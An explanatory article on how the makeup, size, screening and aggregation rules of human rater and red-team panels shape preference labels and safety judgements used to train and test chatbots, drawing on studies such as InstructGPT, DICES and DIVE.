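# How the makeup of rater and red-team panels affects preference labels and safety judgements

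## What can the makeup of a panel change in a preference label or a safety judgement?

Companies that build chatbots employ people to judge what their models write. These raters, also called annotators or labellers, compare answers, mark them as harmful or harmless, and check whether attempts to make a model misbehave have worked. Developers use some of these judgements to train models and others to test them. A panel is the set of people whose judgements go into one label or verdict. It can be one person or a hundred, and its members can be similar or differ in age, politics, nationality or profession. People often judge the same answer differently, so changing who sits on the panel can change the label and, in turn, a model trained on it.

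### One answer, three kinds of record

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to get into a teenager's locked phone. Answer A explains a method. Answer B declines and suggests talking to the teenager first.

A preference label records which of two or more answers a rater judged better. The rater compares answers A and B side by side, usually on a scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a common five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for A, through a tie, to a strong preference for B. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, and then reduced each rating to A or B for training. The preferred answer may still be incorrect or unsafe, because the rater only judged it better than the alternatives shown.

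A safety rating is a rater's judgement of whether a single output is harmful, or how harmful it is. For example, a rater might see only answer A and mark it "unsafe", or give it 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. According to *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), developers can use safety ratings from a varied group to check and improve safety training that follows written guidelines, or they can train the model on the ratings directly.

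The makeup of a red team can affect both which attacks its members think to try and what they count as harm. A red team is a group of people whose job is to provoke harmful or faulty outputs so that the developer can find and fix them. For example, one member might suspect that the chatbot refuses parents but helps anyone who claims to have forgotten their own passcode, and try that story. After the model replies, the tester, a second rater or a panel decides whether the attack succeeded.

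Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers people preferred. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. First, raters rank outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, the developer merges the rankings where several raters judged the same output. Third, the developer uses the merged rankings to train a reward model, which scores answers in place of human raters and learns to score preferred answers higher. Fourth, the developer trains the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A panel that prefers answer B thus nudges the chatbot towards declining, including in conversations no rater will see. Some popular variants skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the labels. Language models now supply part of the feedback, though Lambert writes that leading laboratories still treat human preference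 data as a competitive asset.

### Four choices behind every label

When two panels produce different labels, any of at least four choices made by whoever runs the panels could be responsible, so the difference may not be due to the people on them.

A panel is uniform (the literature says "homogeneous") if its members share the characteristic or viewpoint under study, and mixed if they differ in it. Both terms are relative to a characteristic, so five American nurses form a uniform panel by nationality and profession but perhaps a very mixed one by politics.

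The number of people who judge each item is also part of a panel's makeup. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, point out that the major public preference datasets either have one rater per item or collapse several ratings into one consensus label. With one rater per item, each answer gets only one person's judgement, even if the workforce is drawn from fifty countries. How many raters are enough depends on the purpose and the statistical analysis. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) uses DICES, a dataset of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. For one error measure, the best number of raters per item was 40 when the analysis ignored each rater's habits across items and 100 when it took them into account.

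Panel members may also deliberate, meaning they discuss an item before reaching a verdict, instead of voting independently. Some projects combine the two. For the validation data in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media, two raters judged each sampled item separately and then settled their differences by consensus. The published agreement figures measure how often the raters agreed before this discussion, while the final labels were settled after it.

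The last factor is the aggregation rule, which turns several ratings into one label. The same ratings can produce different labels under different rules. If two of five raters call answer A unsafe, a majority vote labels it safe, the mean gives an unsafe score of 0.4, and an "unsafe if anyone objects" rule labels it unsafe. So comparing a small uniform panel that votes with a large mixed panel that decides by discussion cannot, on its own, show what difference the mix of raters made, because the panels also differ in size and in how they reach a label.

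### Harshness and consistency

The makeup of a panel can affect two outcomes that are easy to run together. Harshness is how often, or how severely, a rater or panel judges a fixed set of outputs harmful. The set has to be fixed, because a panel that flags half of a batch of attacks may well be milder than one that flags a tenth of a batch of recipes. Consistency is whether the same material gets the same verdict again. It has three forms, depending on who judges the second time:

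- a rater's consistency with themselves, when the same person judges the same item on a later day;
- agreement within a panel, which is how far members of one panel give the same item the same rating;
- repeatability across panels, which is how often a second panel, drawn in the same way, reaches the same verdict.

A panel's internal agreement, its harshness and its choice of which answers to flag can vary separately. If two panels of five read the same ten answers, every member of the first might flag the same six, and every member of the second the same three. Agreement within each panel is then perfect, yet the first panel is twice as harsh, which can't be seen from either panel's figures alone. The two panels' verdicts match on seven answers if the second panel's three are all among the first panel's six, and on only one answer if none of them are. Two equally harsh panels can also disagree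 on every answer, if one flags five and the other flags the remaining five.

The meaning of the gap between six and three depends on where the panels came from. If both were drawn from the same pool by the same procedure, the gap shows that the result did not repeat. If one panel was made up of parents and the other of teenagers, the difference in makeup might explain some of the gap, but only the part that exceeds the gap expected between two panels of parents. Studies that compare only one panel of each kind cannot check this.

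Raters can be inconsistent in their own judgements, which limits what any panel can achieve. In a small experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons between chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. When their first preference was only slight, they kept it in 17 of 29 cases, not far above chance.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found similar instability in two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people score chatbot answers, one rater saw the same exchange of greetings three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, nobody saw an identical prompt twice, so the researchers compared near-duplicates. On three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, the same rater's scores differed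 by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. Across all seven similar pairs, scores differed by at least 15 points in 35.66% of comparisons, but this is weaker evidence of instability because four of the pairs differed in ways that a careful rater ought to notice.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that raters who were more consistent than the median gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. When the researchers dropped the highly inconsistent raters, a step that looks like quality control, the panel became harsher and its majority verdict flipped on 18.6% of prompts. Some of this could be a ceiling effect, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so, at least in these data, recruiting from a particular group would not have made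 the panel more consistent.

### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious measure of agreement between two raters is the share of items on which they give the same label. Its weakness is that two people who label almost everything "safe" will agree most of the time without having anything in common but that habit. Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes as one of the most common agreement measures, corrects for this:

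kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed share of matching labels. Pe is the share expected if each rater assigned labels at random but at their own usual rates. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

If two raters each flag 5 of 100 answers as harmful, but never the same ones, they disagree on ten answers and agree on the other 90, so their observed agreement (Po) is 0.90. By chance, both would flag an answer with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and both would pass it with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the agreement expected by chance (Pe) is 0.905. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. The raters are equally harsh and agree on 90% of answers, but they never agree that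 an answer is harmful. If four of their five flags had coincided, raw agreement would have risen only to 98%, but kappa would have risen to about 0.79.

Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts the reasoning from court judgments, ratings of one quality matched exactly on 78.6% of items and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. In parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things*, kappa was exactly zero because one of the two raters had put every item in the same category. Safety data are prone to this problem because one label often dominates, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the corrected measures.

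Not every low kappa is an artefact, though. For the two raters who never flag the same answer, Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa designed for lopsided labels, is about 0.89. That value fairly describes how well they agree on what is harmless, but it is a poor guide for a developer who wants to know what to remove. A reader needs raw agreement, kappa and each rater's flagging rate, because they measure different things.

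Krippendorff's alpha extends the same idea to any number of raters, to items that some raters skipped, and to scales on which a small difference between ratings should count as less disagreement than a large one. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement.

Alpha can measure both a rater's consistency over time and the agreement between raters on a panel. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence in texts and later labelled texts again. Alpha averaged 0.442 between a rater's earlier and later labels, compared with about 0.32 between different raters, so people agreed with themselves only somewhat more than with each other. Some of the change over time may also be learning, which is desirable.

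A panel's combined label can be more reliable than one rater's even when the raters often disagree, because averaging cancels some of their differences. The three experts in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) rated AI answers to mental-health questions. On boundaries and ethical disclaimers, the estimated reliability was 0.087 for one expert's rating and 0.223 for the three experts' average, which is still poor on a scale where 1 would mean that the ratings reflect only real differences between answers. The researchers attribute the disagreement to different clinical frameworks. If they are right, three experts with another mix of frameworks could produce a different average.

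Testing whether labels are repeatable across panels requires paying a second panel. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) used pairs of language models as raters and found that they disagreed on 10–20% of items from BeaverTails, a collection of safety labels. The researchers infer that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people relabelled the set. This estimate needs to be treated with caution because it extrapolates from disagreement between single models to disagreement between groups of people, and no people relabelled the set.

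### Diverse, representative, or simply wrong

Diversity and representativeness are different properties of a panel, though people who want better panels often ask for both as if they were one. A diverse panel includes members of every group that matters for the question, while a representative panel includes them in the proportions of some population. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) treats the first as "coverage" and notes that strict coverage will usually break the proportions, so that averages from the sample no longer match the population.

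If a tenth of the population would flag 60% of a set of answers and everyone else would flag 20%, a representative panel would flag 24% on average. A panel with half its members from each group would flag 40%, so it would look much harsher even though no individual rater is. The evenly split panel gives a far better view of the minority's judgements, and the developer can recover the population figure by weighting the votes. Small panels can hardly be representative, since 59% of randomly drawn panels of five would contain nobody from the smaller group.

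The right panel depends on what the raters are for, and Coyne distinguishes three roles. If raters extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, the best raters are those who most closely reproduce that judgement, even if they are all alike. If raters supply evidence, factual questions call for expertise, and questions about community standards call for something like an opinion poll. Raters may also hold some authority to decide how the system should behave, which Coyne thinks only a random or representative selection of the public could have.

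The roles also affect how to treat disagreement. Xu and colleagues separate annotation error, such as a misread instruction or a wrong click, from legitimate differences in judgement. They cite a 2025 analysis by Zhang and colleagues in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples in two preference datasets, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. In the locked phone example, two raters differ in their values if one thinks that parents may look and the other thinks that they may not. A rater who mistook answer A for a refusal made an error.

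Ghafouri and colleagues add a third case, in which raters interpret the same word differently but each applies their own reading consistently. One rater may take "harmful" to mean illegal, while another may take it to mean bad for the family. Each would give the same answers if the test were repeated. Clearer instructions might remove the disagreement, whereas a new panel might only shift it.

Developers often use agreement between raters as a quality check. Coyne accepts this when raters stand in for the designers or report on facts, but considers it inappropriate when they are supposed to reflect a divided public. In that case, removing raters who disagree with the rest raises agreement by making the panel more uniform.

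## Who labels the data used to train language models?

The best-documented preference panels, from 2022 to 2024, were small. A few dozen people produced most of the labels for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, and for the assistant data that Anthropic published in 2022. Developers have said much less about who labels data for their current models, so the detailed figures here describe earlier panels.

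### Three panels on record

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt and that almost all the prompts were in English. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each.

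Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary survey. About half described themselves as Southeast Asian. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Roughly three quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a degree. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points, and the 20 or so contractors who did not answer may have been quite different.

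The 21 people from OpenAI's earlier panel, which compared summaries, who answered the survey in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) were more likely to be White and American than those on the later panel. Ouyang and colleagues explain that OpenAI could not legally hire contractors on demographic criteria, so it can't have chosen either panel's makeup directly. The nationalities on a panel probably depend a good deal on which vendors the developer uses.

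Anthropic recruited workers in the United States for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started with workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, who held its "Masters" qualification. Roughly 20 of these workers produced about 80% of the data. The researchers kept those whose conversations with the model they judged best, mainly for sophistication and variety, and added freelancers from Upwork, which gave them around 30 "select" workers. A larger group from MTurk worked less regularly and mostly did red-team tasks.

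Of the 28 select workers who answered a survey, 19 were White and three were aged 45 or over. In the larger group of 115, 94 were White and 45 were aged 45 or over. The select workers were clearly younger, but we can't tell from these figures whether this was because they were chosen as lively conversationalists or because they were hired on Upwork. Bai and colleagues had also tried workers from outside the United States. They decided the panel's nationality rather informally, after finding considerably lower quality among these workers in spot checks, and did not study the difference systematically.

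The third panel worked in China. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from Peking University, used 28 full-time raters who had already labelled text for major commercial language models. They earned about $8 to $9 an hour, more than twice Beijing's minimum wage. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, first recommended a label and gave its reasons, and then the rater decided. GPT-4, an eight-person quality team and the researchers each checked samples of the work, and batches that failed GPT-4's check went back for relabelling. In the last check, the researchers wanted more than 85% of the sampled labels to meet their standards.

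Two earlier datasets from the same family, *BeaverTails* (2023) and *Safe RLHF* (2023), also include agreement figures, which give context for the later ones.

| Project | Whose labels the researchers compared | Judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | Screened labellers with each other | Preference | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | Unscreened labellers with each other | Preference | 77.3% |
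| Anthropic (Bai and colleagues) | Crowdworkers with researchers | Preference | about 63% |
| *BeaverTails* | Crowdworkers with each other | Safe or unsafe | 81.7% |
| *BeaverTails* | Crowdworkers with each other | Which answer is less harmful | 60.9% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers with each other | Which answer is safer | 66.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (Ji and colleagues) | Crowdworkers with researchers | Checks of labelled data | 83.8% |

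The agreement rates in this table don't reliably rank the panels, because they also depend on the type of judgement and how much agreement would occur by chance. In *BeaverTails*, agreement was about 21 percentage points higher on whether an answer was safe than on which of two answers was less harmful. If raters are equally likely to choose either of two answers, they will agree 50% of the time by chance, so Anthropic's 63% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.26. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor, although they suspect that their sample of about 320 examples was unlucky.

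The high agreement figure for PKU-SafeRLHF may reflect raters relying on the same GPT-4 recommendations, whether or not those recommendations are good. Ji and colleagues credit the combination of human and AI labelling with making the labels more consistent. One way to test this would be to have the same raters label the same answers without GPT-4's help. A comparison with earlier projects can't replace that test, since the answers and procedures changed as well.

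### What screening for agreement buys and costs

OpenAI gave its applicants a test before hiring them. Ouyang and colleagues list four things they looked for:

- whether the applicant flagged the same text as sensitive as the researchers did;
- whether the applicant ranked answers in the same order as the researchers;
- how well the applicant wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7;
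- which topics or cultural groups the applicant felt able to judge.

InstructGPT's first two screening criteria selected people who already judged as the researchers did. The cutoff for both was 75% agreement, though OpenAI applied it loosely and made the final choice subjectively. The fourth criterion was meant to add breadth among people who mostly shared the researchers' judgement, so that the team could, between them, recognise sensitive content about many different groups.

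OpenAI was not the only developer to screen raters this way. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes agreement with other raters and agreement with experts as the two standard criteria. The second is used to keep only raters who agree closely with the experts. The survey also says that a harmless and helpful chatbot needs raters of varied backgrounds. A developer can seek both close agreement and varied backgrounds, but these aims conflict whenever people's backgrounds affect their answers on the screening test.

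The main benefit is that labels follow a written policy more consistently. This matters most when raters stand in for the designers, the first of Coyne's three roles. OpenAI also trained its contractors, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room. It kept the team small partly to make this contact possible.

Raters' priorities can also change when the policy they follow changes. The contractors put helpfulness to the user first when labelling InstructGPT's training data, but OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same person could properly prefer a risky but useful answer in the first task and reject it in the second. A panel with the same members may therefore become harsher or more lenient because its instructions changed.

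Screening labellers by how often they agree with the researchers narrows the range of judgements on the panel. Suppose 100 people apply, and 30 of them disagree with the researchers about teenagers' privacy. The screening test has 100 comparisons, 40 of which depend on that issue. If everyone labels in line with their own views 90% of the time, the other 70 applicants match the researchers on about 90 comparisons and pass easily. The 30 dissenters match on only about 58 and fail. The resulting panel includes nobody who shares their view, though almost a third of the applicants did.

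If privacy had decided only 10 comparisons, the dissenters would have matched the researchers on about 82 and passed. A 75% cutoff therefore excludes people only when they disagree with the researchers on many comparisons, and that number depends on which comparisons the researchers happened to put in the test. The loss isn't visible in the finished dataset, because it contains no labels from people who were never hired.

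Agreement can also be a bad measure of rater quality. When Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers review one another's conversations, people who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the choice between answers was harder. Dismissing the lowest scorers might have removed the raters who were testing the model hardest.

Anthropic did not filter on agreement. It mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking. This is less likely to work when about 20 people supply most of the data, because each person's quirks then affect thousands of labels.

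### How the held-out labellers compared

Ouyang and colleagues hired a second set of labellers from the same vendors, did not screen them, and used none of their labels for training. These held-out labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the older model it was built on, at about the same rate as the 40 screened labellers who had produced the training data. This is decent evidence that InstructGPT's advantage did not come only from fitting the preferences of those 40 people.

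The researchers also divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%. Some of what the models learned was therefore specific to the labellers in the training groups, but most of it also applied to the group left out.

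The unscreened labellers agreed with each other more often than the screened ones, 77.3% against 72.6%. If screening had made the team more alike in every respect, the screened labellers should have agreed more often. Ouyang and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possibility is that choosing labellers who match the researchers 75% of the time does little to ensure that they match each other. On two-way choices, two people who each agree with the researchers 75% of the time, and whose departures are independent, agree with each other on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of items. The search for people who could judge different groups may also have brought in more varied opinions, or the two sets of labellers may have judged material of different difficulty.

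InstructGPT's screening test rewarded agreement with the researchers, so it very likely brought the panel closer to their views, but there is no evidence that it raised agreement within the panel. The held-out comparison also cannot show how a very different population would judge, because both sets of labelers came from the same vendors. Its headline result concerned which model was better overall, and the gap between the models was large, so the two sets could have differed over what counts as harmful without changing that result. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and their contractors "clearly not representative" of the people who would use the model or be affected by it.

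### Panels recruited for breadth

Some later projects instead recruited people because they might disagree. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) enlisted 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, nearly 40 times as many as InstructGPT. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, reports that the original participants all came from Prolific, a website for paid studies, and covered 75 countries. For the UK and the US, the PRISM researchers recruited samples of 300 people matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity.

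If those two samples account for 600 of the participants, the other 73 countries had about 12 each on average. PRISM is close to representative on three characteristics in two countries and provides broad coverage elsewhere. Even the two census samples include only people who signed up for a research website.

Meta's Community Alignment project dealt with the language barrier more directly. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that 66% of the project's comparisons are in Italian, French, Portuguese or Hindi rather than English. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare different people's judgements of the same prompt.

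PRISM and Community Alignment are research resources. They show that recruiting a broad panel is feasible, but they are not evidence that the panels behind commercial chatbots are similarly broad.

### Labelling workforces in 2025 and 2026

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The companies mostly explain what form the human feedback took. They say far less about how they choose and train raters, or how the raters' backgrounds might affect the labels, and the recent documents are the least informative.

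OpenAI is the clearest case of a developer disclosing less about its labellers. Chalkidis found no further information on how they were hired, selected or prepared in its documentation for any model after InstructGPT, up to GPT-5, released in August 2025. Anthropic published a table of its crowdworkers' demographics in 2022, but for Claude 3 in 2024 it stated that it works with several "data work platforms" which engage and manage the workers. Its Claude 4 documentation has a similar statement. Google's first Gemini report mentions considering diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, but does not make clear whether these include preference labels.

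Journalists have filled some of the gap, mostly by learning about the work from the people doing it. Smith (2025), in Fortune, describes contractors who review people's conversations with Meta's chatbots. Meta hires them through the platforms Alignerr and Outlier, and Scale AI owns Outlier. Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a Guardian report on thousands of workers who rate and moderate the output of Google's AI products, including Gemini. They work through Hitachi-owned GlobalLogic, and Google has also used Accenture and Appen. One rater described having to finish dozens of tasks a day, with ten minutes for each.

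Developers also recruit people for their expertise. Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT on everything from farming* (2026) draws on project documents that show contractors from various occupations writing tasks based on their real work, in fields such as animal husbandry, aviation and music composition. Writing tasks is a different job from judging whether an answer is harmful, so the documents are weak evidence of who sits on OpenAI's safety panels. But if developers do send each question to the relevant profession, a uniform panel could judge each item even when the workforce as a whole is very mixed.

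These reports identify vendors and kinds of work, but they rest on leaked documents and interviews with a few workers (four for the story about Meta and ten for the one about Google), and none fully describes a panel. In the documents Chalkidis reviewed, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses how many people supplied preference labels for its recent models, where they live, their ages and backgrounds, or what test they had to pass. So if a new model refuses more requests than the last one, outsiders can't tell whether the developer changed its raters, changed their instructions, or replaced some raters with a language model.

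## Do some groups of raters judge the same output more harshly than others?

Some groups of raters do judge the same output more harshly on average. In the most detailed study of AI-generated images, women gave higher harm scores than men, and Black raters gave higher scores than White raters. But these gaps are small compared with the spread of individual ratings, and they can shrink or reverse when researchers ask a slightly different question or show people different material.

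### A hundred opinions on every conversation

Safety datasets typically have three to five raters per item, which is too few to compare groups. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more ratings of each chatbot conversation and recorded the raters' demographics. To their knowledge, no earlier resource combined so many ratings per item with a diverse crowd and expert opinions.

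The conversations, each at most five turns long, came from people trying to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters judged the chatbot's last response. In the larger of the two collections, 173 people in India and the US each rated part of a set of 990 conversations, which gave 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. In the smaller collection, 123 people in the US each rated all 350 conversations, so if one group is harsher, it can't be because its members happened to see worse conversations.

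Raters of the smaller set answered 16 questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" made their overall verdict "unsafe". The questions covered harmful content and unfair bias, but also misinformation, political affiliation and the promotion of brands or celebrities, so "unsafe" in DICES is broader than "harmful". About 33% of the verdicts were unsafe, just over 60% were safe, and the rest were unsure.

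Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as suspiciously fast answers or the same label on every conversation. Such filtering is sensible, but it can change a group's measured harshness, because a rater who sincerely finds nothing wrong with any of the conversations looks just like one who isn't reading them. The remaining 104 raters included 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial people. Each group's average covers 350 conversations but comes from at most 25 people, so a few unusually strict members could move it.

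The group differences that Aroyo and colleagues emphasise are mostly in how much members of a group agree with each other. They also conclude that some demographic characteristics matter more than others. The clearest gap in harshness they quantify is between the crowd and in-house trust and safety experts, who write rating guidelines and oversee safety evaluations. One expert labelled each of the 350 conversations, and a pool of five checked the label. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of conversations. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30%, and the reverse happened on only 4%.

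Some of that gap probably comes from the aggregation rule, because a majority vote hides even a large minority that agreed with the experts. But the gap, 30% against 4%, is large enough that the experts were very likely harsher than the typical crowd rater.

### What does a probability of 0.55 mean?

The most detailed evidence for images comes from *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a dataset called DIVE. The researchers combined two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups into 30 demographic groups, such as Black women aged 18 to 27, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each. After quality checks, 637 raters remained in the main analysis, about 21 per group. All lived in the US or the UK.

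Raters judged 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a prompt and the image a model generated from it. Rastogi and colleagues classed 450 of the pairs as possible bias, 300 as sexually explicit and 250 as violent. Each person rated about 50 pairs, and each pair got about 32 ratings from people in 20 to 30 of the combinations. Raters scored each image from 0 ("not at all harmful") to 4 ("completely harmful"), once for how harmful they found it and once for how harmful they thought others would find it.

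Rastogi and colleagues compared pairs of ratings of how harmful images were to the raters themselves. When a woman and a man of the same age group and ethnicity rated images on the same topic, they report a probability of 0.55 that the woman gave the higher score. The figure would be 0.5 if neither gender tended to score higher. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57.

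The complication is ties, which must be common because so many ratings were 0. The usual version of this test (the Mann–Whitney test) counts a tie as half a win for each side, though Rastogi and colleagues do not say how they treated ties. On the usual reading, if 40 of 100 pairs of ratings were tied, 0.55 would mean that the woman's score was higher in 35 pairs and the man's in 25:

(35 + 40/2) / 100 = 0.55

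A figure of 0.55 means that women give the harsher rating in 10 more pairs per hundred than men do, however many pairs are tied. For Black and White raters, 0.57 means a difference of 14 pairs per hundred. The two ratings in a pair share a topic but often concern different images, which adds variation unrelated to the raters. This probably pulls the figures towards 0.5, so the gap on identical images may be somewhat larger.

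The difference between groups looks much bigger in the average scores. Black raters' mean score for harm to themselves was 1.20, which is 56% higher than White raters' mean of 0.77. Individual ratings vary so much that knowing a rater is Black helps very little in predicting their score for a particular image, but a developer who averages thousands of ratings will see the shift clearly.

Age made almost no difference. The largest gap for harm to self, between the youngest group and those aged 44 and over, was 0.503. Rastogi and colleagues report that the effect of age was statistically significant, but the three groups' means differed by only 0.01 of a point, too little to matter when choosing a panel.

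These gaps might not be the same size for ordinary model outputs. Rastogi and colleagues deliberately favoured images on which earlier raters had split. Groups have more room to differ on such images than on ones that everyone accepts or everyone rejects, so a random sample of outputs might show smaller gaps. Everyone in the study had also agreed in advance to see harmful content, so the people who find it most upsetting had probably opted out. If those people are more common in some groups than in others, the study's estimates of the gaps between those groups will be wrong.

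The researchers combined ethnic categories from the recruitment site, so "South Asian" included Southeast Asian raters and "East Asian" included Middle Eastern ones.

### Harm to me and harm to others

When Rastogi and colleagues asked raters how harmful *others* would find the same images, the probability that a woman would give a higher harm score than a man fell from 0.55 to 0.52, and the probability that a Black rater would score higher than a White rater fell from 0.57 to 0.53. Scores rose in every group, but they rose more in the groups that had given lower scores.

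| Raters | Mean harm to self (0–4) | Mean harm to others (0–4) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.39 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 | 0.25 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 | 0.38 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 | 0.33 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 | 0.32 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 | 0.15 |

The order of the groups also changes depending on whether raters judge for themselves or for others, even on the same set of images. Black raters were clearly the harshest when judging for themselves, but South Asian raters were marginally harsher than them when judging for others. Latinx raters scored just below East Asian raters when judging for themselves and well above them when judging for others.

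Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, studied the same raters and confirmed that the rise in harm scores when raters judged for others rather than themselves was significantly larger for men than for women, and for White raters than for everyone else. They tested whether this was because women and non-White raters react strongly to images of people like themselves, which would raise their own harm scores and leave less of a rise when they judge for others. If so, removing those images should shrink the difference.

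Removing the 350 sexual and gender-related images barely changed the difference between women's and men's rises, which went from 0.155 to 0.140 points on the researchers' weighted measure. Removing the 200 images about race and nationality also barely changed the difference between White and non-White raters, which went from 0.071 to 0.074. This is decent evidence against the explanation in the case of women. The test for ethnicity is less precise because it pools four groups, so an image of Mexican men also counts as depicting South Asian raters' identity.

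A more likely explanation is that "How harmful do you find this?" asks for a personal reaction, which varies from person to person, while "How harmful would others find this?" asks everyone to estimate the reactions of roughly the same outside public. A man who isn't bothered by a sexualised picture of a secretary can still predict that other people will be, and score it accordingly. Many of the raters' comments were about who might be offended or traumatised.

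If that is right, ratings of harm to others should also be more consistent across people than ratings of harm to self. Wang and colleagues report agreement scores that fit this, at 0.568 for harm to self and 0.658 for harm to others. But they describe the ratings of harm to self as more consistent, so it would be unwise to rely on these scores.

Whether to ask raters about their own reactions or about harm to others depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know how a varied public will react to a product needs people's own reactions, because asking about harm to others would hide some of the differences between them. A developer who wants one shared standard may prefer to ask about harm to others, but the word "others" is vague, and some raters may picture an average person while some picture whoever would be most hurt.

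Harm scores can also reflect things that developers would not call harm. In the comments, raters described distorted faces and misplaced limbs as disturbing, although the instructions did not ask about image quality. Some raters judged the prompt as well as the image. A group's harsher scores could therefore be partly due to a low tolerance for poorly rendered images.

### Are the people targeted always harsher?

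In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested whether people judge content about their own group more harshly than others do. They used short posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Each post got six ratings, three from members of the group it was about (insiders) and three from other people (outsiders). The 828 raters all lived in the US.

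Suvarna and colleagues took their posts from Toxigen, a collection of machine-written statements about minorities. They used 2,520 posts unchanged and made another 4,302 items by having a language model write a comment before and after a post. Raters scored from 1 to 5 how toxic each post would be to the group it was about.

Insiders and outsiders ended up with different labels on 27.5% of posts, and overall the outsiders were the harsher side. The direction depended on the target:

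- for content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than insiders;
- for content about Asians, outsiders gave lower ratings, so here the insiders were harsher;
- for content about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the cases in which only one side saw harm were more evenly balanced;
- for content about Jewish people, it was more common for outsiders alone to see harm than for insiders alone to see it.

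Belonging to a targeted group made raters harsher in one case and milder in several others, so the claim that it simply makes raters harsher is wrong, at least for this material.

The 27.5% figure overstates how far the groups differ, because panels of three are noisy. Suppose insiders and outsiders judged identically, and each rater had an 80% chance of giving a post its usual label. A majority vote of three raters would give the usual label 89.6% of the time, and two such panels would disagree on about 19% of posts. The direction of the disagreements is better evidence of a real difference, because random error would not consistently make outsiders harsher on posts about women and milder on posts about Asians.

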